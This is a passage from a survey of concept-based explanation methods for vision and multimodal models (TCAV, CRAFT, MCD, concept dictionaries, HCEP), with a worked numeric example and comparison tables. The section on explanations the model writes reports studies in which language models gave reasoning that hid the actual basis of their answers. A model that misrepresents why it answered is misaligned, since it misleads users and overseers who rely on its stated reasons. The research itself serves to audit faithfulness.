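Even a meaningless set of photos produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random photos, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 50%. In one layer of a widely used network, this removed a spurious result that linked zebras to dots. Using the test, they also found that "female" was relevant to the class "apron", and that 30 photos per concept were enough to connect dumbbells with arms.

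To check TCAV scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues printed captions on photos of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photos without captions to see how much each relied on the picture itself. The scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed that reliance.

TCAV tests which concepts would change the label, including concepts the photo doesn't contain. The dictionary methods instead use a sparse code to describe what the embedding contains, some of which may have no effect on the label. TCAV's concepts also don't have to add up to a whole, so a high score for stripes doesn't show how much of the decision other concepts account for.

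### Discovering concepts automatically

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. Later methods find candidate concepts automatically. ACE cuts images into segments, groups similar ones, and tests each group with TCAV. It has to pad and resize the segments to fit the network, which may distort the result.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) use rectangular crops instead, which need resizing but no padding. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), CRAFT splits the network into a first part g, which turns an image into non-negative activations, and a second part h, which turns these into a prediction. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the activations of many crops as sums of a few concept vectors. CRAFT measures a concept's importance by varying its strength and computing how much of the output's variation it causes. It can also split a concept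 into sub-concepts and draw a heat map for each one.

Like HCEP, CRAFT therefore rebuilds a vector from a dictionary. However, the vector comes from inside the classifier, and the original second part of the network still makes the prediction. Users can therefore test whether a concept matters to the model they want to explain.

In Fel and colleagues' main example, a network classifies a photo of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts CRAFT finds are "dirt" and "ski pants", which suggests that the network associates shovels with digging and with people clearing snow. An HCEP path to "shovel" would contain only kinds of objects, so it would show neither association. But CRAFT's concepts are groups of image crops, and "ski pants" is a name that people gave to one of them.

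CRAFT doesn't measure how much of a decision its concepts leave out, but a method called MCD does. MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one and collects everything outside them in a remainder. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the class score. Grobrügge and colleagues combined MCD with a segmentation model that cuts out whole objects and parts, because MCD's own maps tend to be blocky and hard to interpret.

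### Concept dictionaries for multimodal language models

A multimodal language model produces text from an image, so it has no fixed list of classes. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) build a separate dictionary for each word of interest. In their main test model, a CLIP encoder processes the image, a connector compresses the result into ten vectors, and a 32-layer language model turns these into a caption.

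For the word "cat", they collect the images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain it. They take the language model's internal vector at the position where it predicts "cat", from layer 31, and place these vectors side by side in a matrix Z. They then look for a dictionary U and coefficients V that minimise

‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁, with no coefficient below zero

The vectors in U can have negative entries because those in Z do, which is why the method is called *semi*-non-negative factorisation. Each dictionary has 20 concepts.

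Each concept then gets two descriptions: the five images with the largest coefficients, and a list of words obtained by passing the concept vector through the language model's output layer. Because the words come from the model, this method avoids CRAFT's reliance on a person to describe concepts by looking at crops.

All the images for a "cat" dictionary show cats, so its concepts can only describe what varies among them, whereas HCEP's atoms describe what separates cats from other things. Parekh and colleagues also state that they want to understand the model's representations, not its outputs. Explaining why the model wrote "cat" would require also measuring each concept's importance, as CRAFT does. More recent work uses sparse autoencoders, such as those Grandien and colleagues trained on Gemma-4, which cover all words with one dictionary.

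### Explanations the model writes

A multimodal language model can also give a written explanation for its label, such as "cat, because it has whiskers and pointed ears". If the explanation comes after the label, it can't have influenced the label, because these models write one word at a time and earlier words don't depend on later ones. The explanation may still be accurate, but only in the way a person's account of a past decision may be.

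In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning first, so the text can affect the answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the answer depends on the image as well as the text. The model could write about whiskers but base its answer on a sofa in the image. A concept bottleneck prevents this by hiding the image from the final step, and some researchers now build such bottlenecks into language models.

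Nguyen and colleagues cite several audits of written reasoning. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, but their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. These results show that written reasoning can be unfaithful. But both groups tested text-only models that are now old, so the results don't show how often this happens in current multimodal models.

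The same tests would work for images. Someone could change "pointed ears" to "floppy ears" in the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. If it still answered "cat", the ears probably weren't the reason for the answer.

### One cat photo, four explanations

The cat photo from the hand-set example, with the embedding (4.2, 0.1, 1.8, 1.3, 0.2), illustrates how the methods differ. Suppose the photo shows a cat in front of a sofa, and a linear classifier with the weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1, −1) gives it a "cat" score of 4.05.

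To compute an attribution map, Grad-CAM needs the network's inner features. Suppose one feature responds to ears, with a value of 3 at a cat's head and 1 at its body, and another responds to fabric, with a value of 4 at the sofa. If their weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the map is 1.5 at the head, 0.5 at the body and 0 at the sofa, because Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with 0. The map shows that the head mattered most, but not what about it mattered.

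**Concept test.** Let "whiskers" be the direction (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and "toy" the direction (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Their inner products with the weights are 1.1 and −0.5, so more whiskers would raise the score and more toy would lower it. The classifier is linear, so its gradient is the same for every photo, and the TCAV score is 100% for whiskers and 0% for toy. TCAV is more informative in earlier layers, where the gradient varies between photos.

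If "animal" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and "furry" is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the best-fitting flat code is 4.2 times "animal" plus 1.63 times "whiskers" plus 0.83 times "furry".

**Taxonomy path.** As before, HCEP returns animal → mammal → cat, with coefficients of 1.05, 0.9 and 1.3.

The flat code and the path leave the same residual, (0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.2). Multiplying each term by the classifier's weights, as MCD does, splits the score like this:

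| Flat code | Contribution | Taxonomy path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 2.10 | animal | 2.10 |
| whiskers | 1.79 | mammal − animal | 0.90 |
| furry | 0.41 | cat − mammal | 1.30 |
| residual | −0.25 | residual | −0.25 |
| **Total** | **4.05** | **Total** | **4.05** |

Both columns are exact, but one explains the label by whiskers and the other by taxonomic categories. Which is better depends on whether the directions represent the concepts they are named after, and someone would have to test that by changing the photo. The residual also affects this classifier's output, whereas HCEP's own classifier never receives it.

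### The methods side by side

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Labels or examples needed | Applies to | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Which regions mattered? | Inner features and gradients | None | One image | Passes the sanity checks; beats random removal in MRI scans; fails on some networks |
| Integrated gradients | Which pixels account for the score? | Gradients | A baseline image | One image | Near guessing on single-pixel questions |
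| LIME, SHAP | Which regions account for the score? | Outputs only | None for LIME; a baseline for SHAP | One image | Near guessing on single-pixel questions |
| TCAV | Does this concept sway the class? | Hidden layer and gradients | Photos of the concept and the class | A class | Matches the caption experiment |
| CRAFT, MCD | Which recurring patterns sway the class? | Hidden layer and the rest of the network | Photos of the class | A class or one image | Tests that add or delete concepts |
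| SpLiCE | Which words describe the embedding? | Image and text encoders | A word list | One image | Deleting "glasses" makes glasses harder to detect |
| HCEP | Which taxonomy path fits the embedding? | Image encoder | Labelled photos and a taxonomy | One image | Exact for its own classifier; untested for CLIP's decisions |
| Parekh and colleagues' dictionary | What does the model represent when it predicts this word? | Hidden layer and output layer | Captioned photos | One word | Doesn't aim to explain outputs |
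| Self-written text | What reason does the model give? | Outputs only | None | One image | Unfaithful in some text-only tests |

### Direct comparisons and user studies

Nguyen and colleagues use no attribution method or concept test as a baseline, so their experiments can't show whether a path explains a label better than a heat map does. Their metrics don't allow this comparison either, because support precision can't be computed for a heat map, and a path doesn't identify a location in the image.

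The closest thing to such a comparison is still Wan and colleagues' surveys on tree paths and saliency maps, but their paths included a probability for each step, and HCEP's paths don't.

Kim and colleagues tested saliency maps on 50 people, using the networks they had trained on captioned photos. They made the maps with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a photo. The participants saw four photos with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is strong evidence against relying on these two kinds of map, but weaker evidence for TCAV, because the participants saw no TCAV scores.

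Grobrügge and colleagues report that, in studies with people, the concepts their method discovers are easier to understand than those from earlier concept discovery methods. The comparison doesn't include a dictionary with a fixed taxonomy.

The caption experiment would be a good way to compare all these approaches because its answer is known. Someone could print the word "dog" on cat photos and train a classifier on their CLIP embeddings. A heat map might highlight the caption, and SpLiCE might return the printed word, as it did for the text on a sign. HCEP has no atom for printed text, so if the caption moved the embedding far enough, HCEP would return the path to "dog" without showing that the cause was a word and not an animal.
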